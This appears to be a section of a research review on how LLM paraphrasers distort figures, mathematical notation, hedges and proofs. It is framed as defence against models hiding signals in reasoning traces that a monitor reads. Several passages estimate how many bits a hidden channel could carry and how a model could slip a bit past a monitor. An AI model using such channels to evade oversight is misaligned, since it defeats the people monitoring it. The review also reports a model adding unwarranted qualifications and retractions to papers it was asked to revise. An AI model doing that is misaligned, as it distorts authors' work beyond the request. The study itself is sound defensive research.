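Other studies report quite different error rates, largely because they count different things. Singh and colleagues, for example, found no wrong values in their 400 paraphrased questions. Their paraphraser had only 4 billion parameters, so a better model can't explain the difference.

Their texts were easier to paraphrase. Many of the questions were short, and some were as simple as "What is 8 × 6?", whereas a loan summary contains perhaps six figures. If a paraphraser damages each figure independently with probability q, a text with m figures contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᵐ. For m = 6, an error rate of 16% requires q ≈ 2.9%, so the same paraphraser would damage only about 3% of texts with a single figure. This is a simplification, because a paraphraser that drops one amount often drops the others too, and some of the 16% did not involve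 numbers. Still, the number of figures alone could produce a large difference between studies.

The instructions differed as well. Singh and colleagues asked for different words but did not ask the model to break up the text's structure, and the paraphrases varied little. For 138 of the 200 questions, the model produced the same rewording twice, so only 262 of the 400 paraphrases are distinct. Even if none of the 262 contains a wrong value, the true error rate for such questions could be as high as about 1.1%, the upper limit at 95% confidence.

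A paraphraser can also change what a figure means while copying every digit. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, rewrite claims from scientific papers. The prompts had five purposes, from correcting the grammar to adopting a cautious tone, and all of them prohibited changes to the factual content. In the cautious version of one claim, 46.6% of participants became "approximately 46.6%", 9.4% became "about 9.4%" and 13% became "roughly 13%".

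Adding "approximately" makes the claim compatible with more evidence. A table showing 46.9% would refute the original, but perhaps not the rewrite. The study's guidelines for human annotators therefore count the added word as a change of meaning, which comparing the numbers would not detect.

Wu and colleagues searched for hedges that the model had inserted just before a number, a unit or a comparison. They found them in 26.3% of the cautious rewrites and in fewer than 10% of the rewrites for each of the other four purposes, so the rate depends heavily on the instruction. The share of cautious rewrites with a hedged figure is probably lower than 26.3%, because the search also counted hedged comparisons. When told to sound cautious, the model hedged even exact measurements, despite an explicit instruction to leave the facts alone.

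People also disagree about what counts as an error. Four researchers judged whether 282 of the rewritten claims, some with just one inserted word, kept their original meaning. One researcher saw a change in 4.7% of the claims they judged, and another in 32.7%. They did not all judge the same claims, but a sevenfold difference is probably due more to their standards than to the texts. The 16% from the loan experiment is therefore comparable to a rate from another study only if both studies define damage similarly.

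### Mathematical notation

There seem to be no published error rates for the most obvious kinds of damage to notation: inconsistently renamed symbols, lost subscripts, changed inequality signs and formulas misstated in words. The closest evidence comes from *FormInv*, in which Thomas and Thomas (2026) had GPT-4o reword true theorems, then looked for rewordings that had become false.

One check for faulty rewordings has nine models judge whether each theorem and each rewording is true. If at least six of them accept the original theorem but reject a rewording, the rewording is probably at fault. The check flagged 11 of 366 items (3.0%). Seven of these misused "if and only if", which is a logical error. The other four had two kinds of error that are closer to notation.

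One kind of error confused a relation with an operation. Mathematicians read 0 | n as "0 divides n", meaning that n equals 0 times some whole number, which is true when n is 0. GPT-4o turned this statement into n ÷ 0, an operation with no defined value. "Divides" and "divided by" sound alike, but they put the numbers in opposite orders.

The other kind left out the type of object a theorem was about. The statement may then be too broad even though the formula looks the same. For example, x² ≥ 0 is true for every real number x but not for every complex number, since i² = −1, so a paraphraser that drops the words "for real x" can make the claim false.

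The 3% rate probably understates the errors, because the method detects only those that make a true theorem false. Suppose a paraphraser turns "n² ≥ n for every whole number n" into "n² > n for every whole number n". The new claim fails for 0 and 1, so the models would probably reject it. But if the original is "n² > n for every n ≥ 2" and the paraphraser changes > to ≥, the new claim is weaker but still true, and the models should accept it. Thomas and Thomas tested their method on nine deliberate errors, and it caught all eight that changed the correct answer but missed the one that did not.

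They also applied the method to MathCheck, a published benchmark that includes reworded mathematics problems, and found four wrong paraphrases in 129 groups. The resulting 3.1% is a rate per group, so the rate per paraphrase is probably lower.

Some of the rewordings in *FormInv* changed only the notation, such as from n mod n to n % n, or from √x ≥ 0 to 0 ≤ √x. Thomas and Thomas report how often models answered these items wrongly, but not how often GPT-4o made mistakes when writing them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 16.7% of the items with a reversed comparison, and GPT-4o was wrong on none. Even a correct change of notation can therefore reduce performance.

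Nobody seems to have measured how often paraphrasing breaks notation, but it is possible to work out where breaks are likely. Renaming a symbol is safe if the paraphraser changes every occurrence and chooses a name not already in use. In "the sum of k for k from 1 to n", the paraphraser can safely replace n with m. Replacing n with k makes the sum run "from 1 to k", so k stands for both the changing value and its limit. If a proof defines δ at the start and the paraphraser changes only that occurrence to d, every later δ lacks a definition.

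Subscripts and superscripts depend on layout, which plain text doesn't have. The term after aₙ in a sequence has the subscript n + 1, but if it is flattened to "an+1", it could also mean aₙ + 1. In the sequence 2, 4, 8, 16, the term after a₂ is 8, but a₂ + 1 is 5. The heavy prompt in the loan experiment would make this problem worse, because it permits only ASCII, a set of 128 characters that lacks ≤, √, Greek letters and raised digits. This restriction removes signals hidden in lookalike characters and does no harm to a loan summary, but in a proof it would force the paraphraser to rewrite nearly every formula, and x² might become x^2 or simply x2.

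A paraphraser can reverse the meaning of an inequality by swapping its sides without reversing the sign, so that 3 ≤ x becomes x ≤ 3. Words for ranges are often less exact than symbols. "Between 1 and 10" covers ten whole numbers if it includes the endpoints and eight if it doesn't, whereas 1 ≤ x ≤ 10 explicitly includes them.

Putting a whole formula into words is riskier still, because spoken English has no brackets. "The square root of x plus one" could mean √x + 1 or √(x + 1), which equal 4 and about 3.16 when x is 9. "Three times n squared" could mean 3n² or (3n)², which equal 12 and 36 when n is 2. Longer wording can remove the ambiguity, but a paraphraser that aims for smooth prose will tend to avoid the longer wording.

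One safeguard is to keep numbers and formulas unchanged. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash paraphrased questions under instructions to copy every number and LaTeX formula exactly. A script then compared the numbers in the original and the paraphrase, and the model tried again until they matched.

The script enforces only part of the instruction, since comparing numbers does not reveal swapped values or a change from ≤ to <. A program could prevent such changes within formulas by replacing each formula with a placeholder before paraphrasing and restoring it afterwards. The paraphraser could still move or delete a placeholder, or wrongly change nearby words such as "for every" or "unless".

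A paraphraser that copies formulas unchanged also copies any signal hidden in their notation. A single inequality can carry only a bit or two, but a derivation with 100 of them could carry 100 bits or more.

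## Hedged claims

Even if a program shields every number and formula from the paraphraser, the paraphraser can still change the hedges, which are words or phrases that indicate how well the evidence supports a claim, such as "may", "probably", "the results suggest" or "to our knowledge". For example, a promising trial with 20 patients could justify "The drug may reduce fever" but would be too small to establish "The drug reduces fever". If a paraphraser drops "may", a fact-by-fact comparison would find nothing missing, because both sentences name the same drug and the same effect.

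*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chest X-ray report that noted extra empty space behind the breastbone and listed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition, as one of several possible explanations. When Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model, paraphrased the report, it gave the disease as the explanation. A doctor who saw only the paraphrase might start treating the patient for the disease.

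The team calls this certainty distortion, a change in how confidently a text expresses a claim when the rewrite was meant to preserve its meaning. They separate it from factual error because a claim can lose its hedge and still be true. They cite *How LLMs distort our written language* (2026) by Abdulhai and colleagues for the broader point that models alter the meaning of what people write.

### Measuring certainty distortion

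Let c(x) be the certainty that a text x expresses, from 0 to 1. For an original x₀ and its rewrite x₁, the shift is δ = c(x₁) − c(x₀). Certainty distortion (CD) is the share of pairs for which δ ≠ 0. It is the sum of CD↑, the share with δ > 0, and CD↓, the share with δ < 0. If 30 of 100 rewrites sound more certain than their originals and 20 sound less certain, CD↑ is 30%, CD↓ is 20% and CD is 50%. Averaging δ would hide much of this distortion because shifts in opposite directions cancel.

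No tool measures c(x) directly. Belem and colleagues first tried existing classifiers that score one text at a time, but these gave nearly every confident sentence the top score. One classifier scored a sentence with "suggested" at 0.997 and a version with "strongly support" at 0.999. The team therefore had GPT-5.4 mini compare the two texts side by side instead.

The judge receives the texts labeled "Text A" and "Text B", with no indication of which is the original. It lists the signs of certainty in each, then picks one of five answers, from "Clearly A" through "No Clear Difference" to "Clearly B". It does this twice, with the order reversed the second time. If the two answers name the same text but differ in strength, the milder one counts. If they name different texts, the pair counts as a tie.

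To check the judge, the team had 129 people compare 240 pairs on the same scale. The annotators agreed only weakly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance. The judge's rank correlation with the average human answer was 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a typical annotator against the average of the others. Ignoring ties, this means the judge and the human average put two pairs in the same order about 74% of the time. The judge is therefore at least as good as one more annotator, but that standard is easy to meet when annotators disagree this much.

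### What the paraphrasers did

The source texts were 397 one-sentence scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports, half of the latter chosen because they contained a hedge or similar marker. Five models paraphrased all of them. They also rewrote the scientific findings as if for *The New York Times* and the radiology sentences in plain language for patients. The prompts were short, like those an ordinary user might write. In the table, "ratio" is the number of upward shifts for each downward one across both tasks in that field.

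| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news | Ratio | Medical, paraphrase | Medical, plain language | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 0.9 | 25.8% | 12.5% | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 1.5 | 29.1% | 20.1% | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 1.7 | 24.3% | 26.8% | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 2.0 | 31.1% | 18.2% | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 1.0 | 38.3% | 26.0% | 0.6 |

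Plain paraphrasing changed the expressed certainty of 37.5–64% of the scientific findings. Claude, Gemini and Qwen raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it on both the scientific and the medical texts. GPT-5.4 nano and Llama raised and lowered certainty about equally often on the scientific texts. On the medical texts, Llama lowered certainty more often than it raised it.

Much of the net increase in certainty in the scientific results comes from the news task, where the five models together raised certainty in 39.7% of outputs and lowered it in 24.6%. When they paraphrased the same findings, the figures were nearly even, at 26.7% and 23.9%. (Belem and colleagues give a ratio of 1.4 for paraphrasing, apparently the average of the five models' separate ratios.) In the news versions, Claude and Gemini often used openings like "Scientists have" and verbs like "discovered",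 while GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept "We find".

The tilt toward certainty is stronger for tentative sources. Every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50–75% of the least certain scientific findings but lowered the certainty of only 20–50% of the most certain ones. Confident findings have little room to gain certainty and tentative ones have little room to lose it, but that alone would produce similar rates at both ends. Working notes contain many tentative steps, so they may be more prone to this shift than a polished abstract.

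The measure counts slight and clear shifts alike, so the 37.5–64% range doesn't show how serious they are. The range also depends on where "no clear difference" ends, which the human check doesn't settle. That check tested whether the judge ranks pairs as people do, and a judge could rank them well while calling too many of them different. Moving the boundary could change the range considerably. The comparison of upward with downward shifts is more reliable, because an oversensitive judge would probably add some of both.

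Some published examples plainly lose the hedge. "The cardiac silhouette appears top normal in size" became "The heart is a normal size", which the judge scored +2, the maximum. Other scores are harder to accept. The judge also gave +2 to a rewrite of a warning that fluid around the heart "would be difficult to exclude", although in the new sentence it was still difficult to determine whether there was any fluid. When one model replaced "likely similar to" with "likely resemble", the judge gave +0.5. Belem and colleagues printed these pairs because the judge and an older classifier disagreed about them, so they are not typical, but they show how fine the distinctions can be.

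A separate test also suggests that many shifts are small. Three members of the team labelled 150 pairs in which a model had deliberately raised, lowered or preserved the certainty. They agreed well on the raised and lowered pairs (a kappa of about 0.74, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance), so people can evidently recognize a deliberate shift, but they agreed poorly on the unchanged pairs (0.22). The 129 annotators may have agreed weakly because many ordinary paraphrases fall near the boundary between changed and unchanged certainty, though the researchers also had more practice than people recruited online.

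However, the judge found less distortion in news sentences that people had written about the same findings, with a CD of 23.9% against 44.3–75.3% for the models. The comparison somewhat favors the human writers, because the dataset had been filtered for news sentences that closely matched the findings.

Certainty changed less often in whole documents than in isolated sentences. It changed in 15–25% of the claims that the judge could match to the rewritten version in 500 academic abstracts, and in 2–5% of the matched sentences in 800 radiology reports. In the abstracts, shifts towards greater certainty were 3.1 to 11.3 times as common as shifts towards less. These figures are less reliable than the sentence results because they cover summaries and simplifications as well as paraphrases, and no human study has tested the matching step. They are still a reason not to apply a rate for isolated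 sentences to a long text.

### Repeated paraphrasing

Each model paraphrased the text five times, working from its own previous output after the first pass. In the scientific findings, nearly all the distortion appeared on the first pass, but in the radiology sentences, upward shifts in certainty kept accumulating. Compared with the original, Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised certainty in 20% of the radiology sentences after one pass and in 40% after five. The rate of downward shifts barely changed, staying below 15% for every model except Llama.

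The growth is slower than it would be if the passes were independent. If each pass hardened a fifth of the sentences still intact, five passes would harden 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%. Many sentences probably had no hedge to lose, since the team chose only half of them for containing one.

Hedge density may also explain the difference between the fields. The radiology texts had 4.84 markers of uncertainty per 100 words, compared with 1.54 in the scientific texts, so later passes had more hedges left to remove from the radiology texts. Each pass can remove more hedges but has no information about those already dropped, which would make the drift one-way, although the experiment didn't test this mechanism.

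### Instructions and decoding

Belem and colleagues added three instructions to the scientific prompts, one after another: preserve the meaning, add no unsupported content, and keep the certainty of the original.

Most paraphrasing prompts already contain an instruction to preserve meaning, but this instruction barely reduced the share of paraphrases that became more certain, from 26.7% to 25.8%. All three instructions together reduced the share with a changed level of certainty from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. Most of the improvement in paraphrases came from upward shifts, which fell from 26.7% to 19.4%, while downward shifts fell only from 23.9% to 20.7%. This removed the bias toward confidence, since upward shifts were no longer more common than downward ones.

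A paraphraser normally picks each word partly at random, but with greedy decoding it always picks the most probable word. Belem and colleagues repeated their experiments with greedy decoding to check whether random sampling caused the distortion. Distortion rose by 9–20%, and most of the additional shifts were upward. In earlier studies, lower randomness had reduced other kinds of loss. Perhaps the most likely wording of a finding is a confident one. Greedy decoding makes a paraphraser's output repeatable and so easier to audit, but here it would increase distortion and remove the randomness that helps to break up a hidden signal.

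### Models that add doubt

Rewriting can also weaken claims. In the previous section's experiment with scientific claims, a request for a cautious tone led a model to put "roughly" before exact figures. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a similar tendency without any request for caution. They had 12 models revise 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that predate ChatGPT so that each paragraph would hold up under peer review. A thirteenth model then recorded what happened to each original claim.

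GPT-6 Astra softened 38% of the claims, by weakening them or limiting them to the tested settings, and retracted another 7.9%. GPT-4o, a much older model, softened 15%, Claude Opus 5.5 12% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 8%. No model except GPT-6 Astra retracted more than 1%. GPT-6 Astra also added many qualifications that had no basis in the paragraph it was given. In passages that analyzed results, it wrote 1.30 sentences with such qualifications per 100 words, compared with 0.04 in the authors' originals.

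These additions nearly vanished when the models were asked only to polish a paragraph, and every model stayed at the level of the originals. After three rounds of polishing, GPT-6 Astra had retracted 0.2% of the claims. When it wrote a critical review of each paragraph and revised the text in response, it retracted 25.3% in the first round. Claude Opus 5.5 retracted 1.2% under the same procedure. One revision by a GPT model changed "this network has better stability properties" to a statement that the authors "do not claim" this.

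Even without mentioning review, a request to make the paragraph scientifically accurate led GPT-6 Astra to add about 80% as many unfounded qualifications as the request to make it hold up under review. Someone writing a paraphrasing prompt could accidentally cause this by adding "Make sure every statement is accurate" as a safeguard. That instruction invites the paraphraser to check the claims instead of passing them on.

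Some of the added doubt was justified. Two doctoral students compared 58 claims with the full papers and agreed that GPT-6 Astra had changed 48 of them. Both considered 28 of the changes warranted and 10 unnecessary. Both counted only 18 changes as retractions, although the automatic tracker had marked 46, so the retraction rates above are probably too high. A warranted correction is an improvement in editing, but in paraphrasing it is still a loss of fidelity, just like a silently corrected bug, because monitoring requires an accurate record of the first model's claims, including the overstated ones.

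A model that grades the rewritten text for quality may not detect this, and could give the less faithful of two paraphrases the higher score. Two AI reviewers scored revised paragraphs from 1 to 10, then scored them again after another model had removed the unfounded qualifications. The average overall score fell by 0.82 points, even though the students agreed that 36 of the 60 such qualifications they examined gave a careful reader no new information.

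### Whether direction depends on the model or the task

One study found that paraphrasing often changes certainty, while Liao and colleagues found that polishing hardly does. These findings may be compatible, because polishing usually keeps most of the wording. Liao and colleagues also mainly counted added doubt, so a polished paragraph that had become too confident could still count as unchanged. Their models were newer and mostly larger, too.

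Belem and colleagues also ran two of their tasks on larger models, so models and tasks can be compared directly. The downward figures below are total distortion minus upward distortion.

| Model | News: raised | News: lowered | Medical paraphrase: raised | Medical paraphrase: lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 23.2% | 21.1% | 20.8% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.1% | 24.4% | 9.8% | 1.3% |
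| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% | 16.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6% | 25.2% | 19.9% | 9.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% | 26.7% | 11.4% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% | 17.4% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6% | 26.7% | 14.8% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% | 15.5% | 3.1% |

Whether a paraphrase raises or lowers certainty depends on both the model and the task. On the news task, GPT-5.4 lowered certainty twice as often as it raised it, while Gemini 3.5 Flash did the opposite by a wider margin. The texts and prompt were the same, so that difference is due to the model. But on the radiology sentences, GPT-5.4 raised certainty almsix times as often as it lowered it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the reverse switch, from mostly raising certainty on the news task to mostly lowering it on the radiology sentences. Larger models did not reliably distort less. Within the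 Claude family, distortion on the news task fell with size, from 74.8% to 55.7%, but on the medical task it stayed between 27% and 29%.

The cause is still uncertain. Belem and colleagues tested whether models strengthen claims they already treat as true and found no meaningful correlation. They suggest that models may have learned the conventions of each genre, such as the confident tone of science journalism, or that training on human preferences rewards answers that sound decisive. Genre conventions would explain the differences between tasks better than a general preference for confidence, which can't easily account for GPT-5.4's news rewrites or GPT-6 Astra's behaviour under review.

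Not every paraphraser exaggerates certainty. To correct for the distortion, an operator would have to measure its direction for the particular model, prompt and kind of text, and measure it again after changing any of them.

### A standard phrase in a reasoning trace

In a reasoning trace, hedges often express the model's assessment of its own progress. Roger's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do* includes a trace in which a paraphraser turned such a hedge into a flat statement. The problem gives three corners of a rectangle as the complex numbers 5 + 10i, 7 + 2i and 11 + 3i and asks for the fourth. The model works out the displacements between the corners, lists two possible arrangements of the sides and then writes, "Actually I think I was making this too complicated," which the paraphraser changed to "This is wrong."

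The original is a tentative complaint about the method, but the paraphrase misleadingly states that there is an error. The displacements are correct, and the first arrangement on the list is the right one. Its two sides, 2 − 8i and 4 + i, are perpendicular because 2 × 4 + (−8) × 1 = 0, so the fourth corner is at 9 + 11i. A monitor reading the paraphrase would conclude that the model had made and noticed a mistake, when it had dropped a sound approach because it seemed like too much work.

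The change came more from the instructions than from a general tendency to sound confident. To remove signals hidden in phrasing, Roger's prompt gave the paraphraser standard phrases to use when the reasoning changed course. "This is wrong" appears in the paraphrases of both printed problems, including the one where the original only paused to double-check a correct result. In another version of the rectangle trace, the paraphraser wrote "This doesn't help with X" without replacing the X, so it was clearly filling in a template. The original had only proposed to think more carefully at that point.

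The model that Roger trained on the paraphrases also used the phrase "This is wrong." In one trace, it correctly finds that the cosine of 330° is √3/2, writes the phrase, and then wrongly argues that the value should be negative. A single trace can't show that the phrase caused the mistake, and the model's overall accuracy barely changed.

A larger set of standard phrases would do less damage. The prompt could provide one for a definite error, one for a suspected error, one for a method that is too long and one for a routine check. This would leave a little more room for a hidden signal, up to 2 bits for each choice among the four. But each phrase would make a claim about the step before it, so a monitor could compare the two and detect, for example, a model that wrote "This is wrong" after a correct calculation in order to send a bit.

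## Proof steps and formal proofs

A proof contains few hedges, because each step either follows from what came before or doesn't. Whether a step follows can depend on the order of the quantifiers, the assumptions in force, the direction of an "if", whether an inequality is strict, and whether a list of cases is complete. Proofs express much of this in ordinary words, so a paraphrase can change it even if every formula stays the same. The table gives four invented examples.

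| What the step depends on | Original | Rewording | Why the rewording fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope of an assumption | "Suppose n is odd. Then n² − 1 is divisible by 8." | "n² − 1 is divisible by 8", moved ahead of the assumption | n = 2 gives 3 |
| Direction of "if" | "n is even if it is divisible by 4" | "n is even exactly when it is divisible by 4" | 6 is even |
| Strictness | "Every term is less than 1, so the limit is at most 1" | "Every term is less than 1, and so is the limit" | The terms 1 − 1/n have the limit 1 |
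| Complete cases | "x is positive, zero or negative" | "x is either positive or negative" | Nothing covers x = 0 |

The word "if" is especially awkward to paraphrase because mathematicians use it in two ways. It means "if and only if" in a definition, such as "a whole number is even if it is twice a whole number", but usually not in a theorem, so a paraphraser has to tell definitions from theorems. Thomas and Thomas found that misuse of "if and only if" was the most common fault in reworded theorems.

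A proof with a damaged step can still have a true conclusion, so someone who checks only the conclusion can miss the damage. If the proof with the missing case was meant to show that x² ≥ 0, the result still holds at x = 0, but the text no longer proves it there.

### From continuity to uniform continuity

Of the small edits a paraphraser can make, reordering quantifiers does the most damage. A function f is continuous if, for every point x and every tolerance ε > 0, there is a distance δ > 0 such that |f(y) − f(x)| < ε whenever |y − x| < δ. A paraphraser that varies the sentence structure might write, "For every tolerance ε > 0 there is a distance δ > 0 such that, at every point x, |f(y) − f(x)| < ε whenever |y − x| < δ."

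Every formula is the same, but δ can differ from point to point in the original, while a single δ has to work at every point in the rewording. This stronger property is called uniform continuity.

The function f(x) = x² has the first property but not the second. Since |y² − x²| = |y − x| · |y + x|, the smaller of 1 and ε/(2|x| + 1) works as δ at any given x. For ε = 1, this δ shrinks as x grows, from about 0.048 at x = 10 to 0.0005 at x = 1,000. No single δ works for every x, because for any δ > 0, the points x = 1/δ and y = x + δ/2 are less than δ apart, but their squares differ by 1 + δ²/4, which is more than 1.

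The reworded sentence would be true on a closed interval such as 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, because every continuous function there is also uniformly continuous. But that is itself a theorem (the Heine–Cantor theorem), and the reworded proof would use it without citing it. The error would then be a missing step, which is harder to notice than a false statement.

### Translating paraphrased mathematics

Three studies paraphrased mathematics and then had language models translate the paraphrases for a proof checker. They mainly tested the translators, but their results also show how hard it is to measure a paraphraser's damage this way.

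Moore and Shah (2025), in *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing*, used GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write and translate the paraphrases. The models translated mostly competition problems from the miniF2F benchmark into Isabelle and undergraduate theorems from ProofNet into Lean. Isabelle and Lean are both proof checkers. The table shows how often the first attempt compiled, meaning the checker accepted it as well-formed.

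| Translator and checker | Original wording | GPT paraphrase | Claude paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Isabelle | 12.3% | 20.9% | 13.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Lean | 9.7% | 7.3% | 7.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Isabelle | 10.7% | 12.7% | 8.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Lean | 37.5% | 45.3% | 47.2% |

Paraphrasing raised the rate in five of the eight comparisons. The models wrote the paraphrases from the benchmark's formal statements rather than from the original English, which may explain the increases. Such text probably follows the formal structure closely, which would make it easier to translate back. Moore and Shah checked the meaning only with embedding similarity, which can miss a swapped quantifier. Compilation may not catch the error either, because a false statement can compile as easily as a true one.

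Feng, Lou and Sharma (2026), in *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization*, paraphrased with fixed rules instead. Each of their 60 rules makes one small edit, such as changing "if P then Q" to "whenever P, Q", and leaves the formulas as they are, so changes in meaning should be rare. They had a model translate both wordings of each theorem into Lean, then searched automatically for a proof that the two Lean statements were equivalent. For four OpenAI models, the share of pairs found equivalent ranged from 19% to 56%.

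Most of the mismatches came from Lean code that failed to compile. For "if |G| = 132 then G is not simple", the model o1 correctly used the library's name `IsSimpleGroup`. When "implies" replaced "if... then", o1 wrote `SimpleGroup`, which doesn't exist. Such invented names caused 34–50% of the failures on the undergraduate theorems. When both translations compiled, they were usually almost the same, and 266 of the 401 pairs compared had identical structure.

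Rewording also had more effect on which theorems compiled than on how many did. GPT-5.4's translations compiled for 11.7% of the original undergraduate theorems and 11.4% of the reworded ones.

The published figures aren't quite consistent with Feng and colleagues' statement that they counted any translation that failed to compile as non-equivalent. On the undergraduate theorems, every OpenAI model had at least 19.1% equivalent pairs, but both translations compiled in at most 14.3% of pairs. Perhaps their program treated identical outputs as equivalent even when neither compiled.

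One of the two printed failures is arguably an improvement. The theorem is that the numbers 0 to n − 1 are not a group under multiplication modulo n, for n > 1. In a group, every element has an inverse. When the sentence began with "Prove that", the model o3 wrote a Lean statement that these numbers have no group structure at all. When it began with "We show that", the model wrote that some number a has no b with ab = 1.

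The first version is false, since the same numbers are a group under addition. The second is true, because 0 has no inverse, and it matches the meaning of the English theorem. Feng and colleagues nevertheless treat the first as correct, because it matches the benchmark's reference, and call the second too weak.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (Gui, Yang and Shi, 2026) tests paraphrases of whole proofs as well as statements. Two models each rewrote 744 problems in two styles, one free and one in numbered steps. Seven translators then translated the original and the four paraphrases of each problem into Lean. A translation counted as fully correct if Lean accepted it and a judge model found that both its statement and its proof matched the English. The table shows results for three of the translators.

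| Translator | miniF2F, original | miniF2F, paraphrases | MATH-500, original | MATH-500, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.2% | 18.9–22.5% | 26.4% | 23.6–24.6% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 1.2% | 7.4–12.7% | 8.2% | 5.0–7.4% |
| ProofBridge | 21.3% | 17.6–19.7% | 13.4% | 12.6–15.2% |

Gemini did better with every paraphrase than with the original on miniF2F, and worse with every paraphrase on MATH-500.

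The rates are low partly because each translator had only one attempt. When ProofBridge had eight attempts, the share of miniF2F problems with at least one translation that compiled rose from 38% to 87%. Current systems can do far more. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes Anthropic's machine translation of a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which produced 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days.

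### Why the scores don't measure damage

A translator's score can fall after paraphrasing because the paraphraser changed the meaning, because the translator handles the new style badly, or by chance. Gui and colleagues have evidence on each of these causes.

Their paraphrasers probably introduced few errors. The prompts prohibited changing any constant, quantifier or inequality, and 96.4% of the paraphrases kept every number and symbol exactly. The rest differed only in formatting. The team also read 100 paraphrases and found no change in meaning, though with a sample of that size, the true rate of changed meaning could still be about 3%.

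Chance explains most of the disagreement between single outputs. When ProofBridge translated the same miniF2F text twice, exactly one output was fully correct in 18.4% of cases. With two different styles of the same problem, this rose only to 20.1%. The team did not repeat this test with Gemini, but Gemini's results ranged from 17.2% to 22.5%, a difference of 13 problems out of 244, and some of that difference may also be chance.

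Translators can also hide damage to a proof by repairing it. Gui and colleagues changed single numbers, symbols and steps in the English to see whether the changes would appear in the Lean version. In one proof they changed "Rewrite 4 as 2²" to "Rewrite 4 as 5²", but ProofBridge still wrote that 4 = 2². When they altered a number in a miniF2F proof, Gemini restored the original value in 95.9% of the cases where the judge could find either value in the output. When they deleted the justification for a step, the seven translators supplied one in 57–86% of cases.

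As a result, Gemini was fully correct on 17.0% of the miniF2F proofs with an altered number and 17.2% of the intact ones. On MATH-500, the altered numbers did lower its score, from 26.4% to 19.0%. But on miniF2F, faithful paraphrases changed the score by up to 5 points, compared with 0.2 points for planted errors. An operator who wants to know whether a paraphraser damages proofs therefore has to compare the paraphrase with the original directly, or use a translator that reproduces mistakes.

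### Rewriting proofs that are already formal

Translation is unnecessary if the model writes its proof in Lean from the start. A Lean proof consists of a statement followed by commands that establish it. If a paraphraser breaks a step, the proof fails Lean's check, whereas a broken step in an English proof may go unnoticed.

A single attempt at rewriting a formal proof often breaks it. Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *ProofOptimizer*, trained a small model to shorten Lean proofs. Of its 12,416 rewrites of miniF2F proofs, 63.2% still passed Lean's checker, compared with 26.8% of its 4,800 rewrites of proofs from PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems. The PutnamBench proofs were more than four times as long on average, so each rewrite had more chances to go wrong. A second model repaired 62.2% of the failures on miniF2F and 17.4% on PutnamBench, but most of the repaired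 proofs were longer than the originals.

These failures waste computing time but don't reduce fidelity, because the system discards any rewrite that fails the proof check and keeps the proof it had. Gu and colleagues cut the miniF2F proofs by an average of 87.9% and the Putnam proofs by 57.2% by repeatedly shortening the best proof so far. Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Lean Refactor*, used larger models and cut competition proofs by over 70%, but research code, which relies on many more results from elsewhere, by only a little over 20%.

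A proof can also pass in one version of Lean and fail in another, because updates often rename parts of the library. In *Par for the Proof*, Rao, Gupta and colleagues (2026) therefore tested their rewrites in every version the task required. They shortened 60 proofs by 80.2%, at an average cost of $2.83 per proof, and all 67 checks in other versions passed. *Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen* (2026) describes another system for the same 60 tasks, which also replaces a proof only if Lean has verified the new one.

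All these systems aim for shorter or faster proofs, and no study seems to have tested whether they remove hidden signals. Shortening a proof would remove many arbitrary choices, but perhaps not all. The length measure in *ProofOptimizer* ignores comments and doesn't penalize long names, so a signal in either could survive.

### What a proof checker preserves

A successful check guarantees that the rewritten proof establishes the same theorem, but not that it uses the same argument. *ImProver 2* (Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues, 2026) calls two proofs "semantically equivalent" if both are valid proofs of one statement in the same context. By that definition, a proof by induction that 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 is equivalent to one that pairs the first number with the last, the second with the second-last and so on, although the pairing also shows a reader where the formula comes from.

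Rewriting a proof to make it shorter tends to remove this kind of explanation. In one example from *ImProver 2*, the original proves the two directions of an "if and only if" separately, while the shortened version leaves nearly everything to automatic search commands. Gu and colleagues found shortened proofs that had replaced a quick argument with a slow check of every case. Such a rewrite could mislead someone who reads the proof to learn how a model reached its result, although the theorem is just as certain as before.

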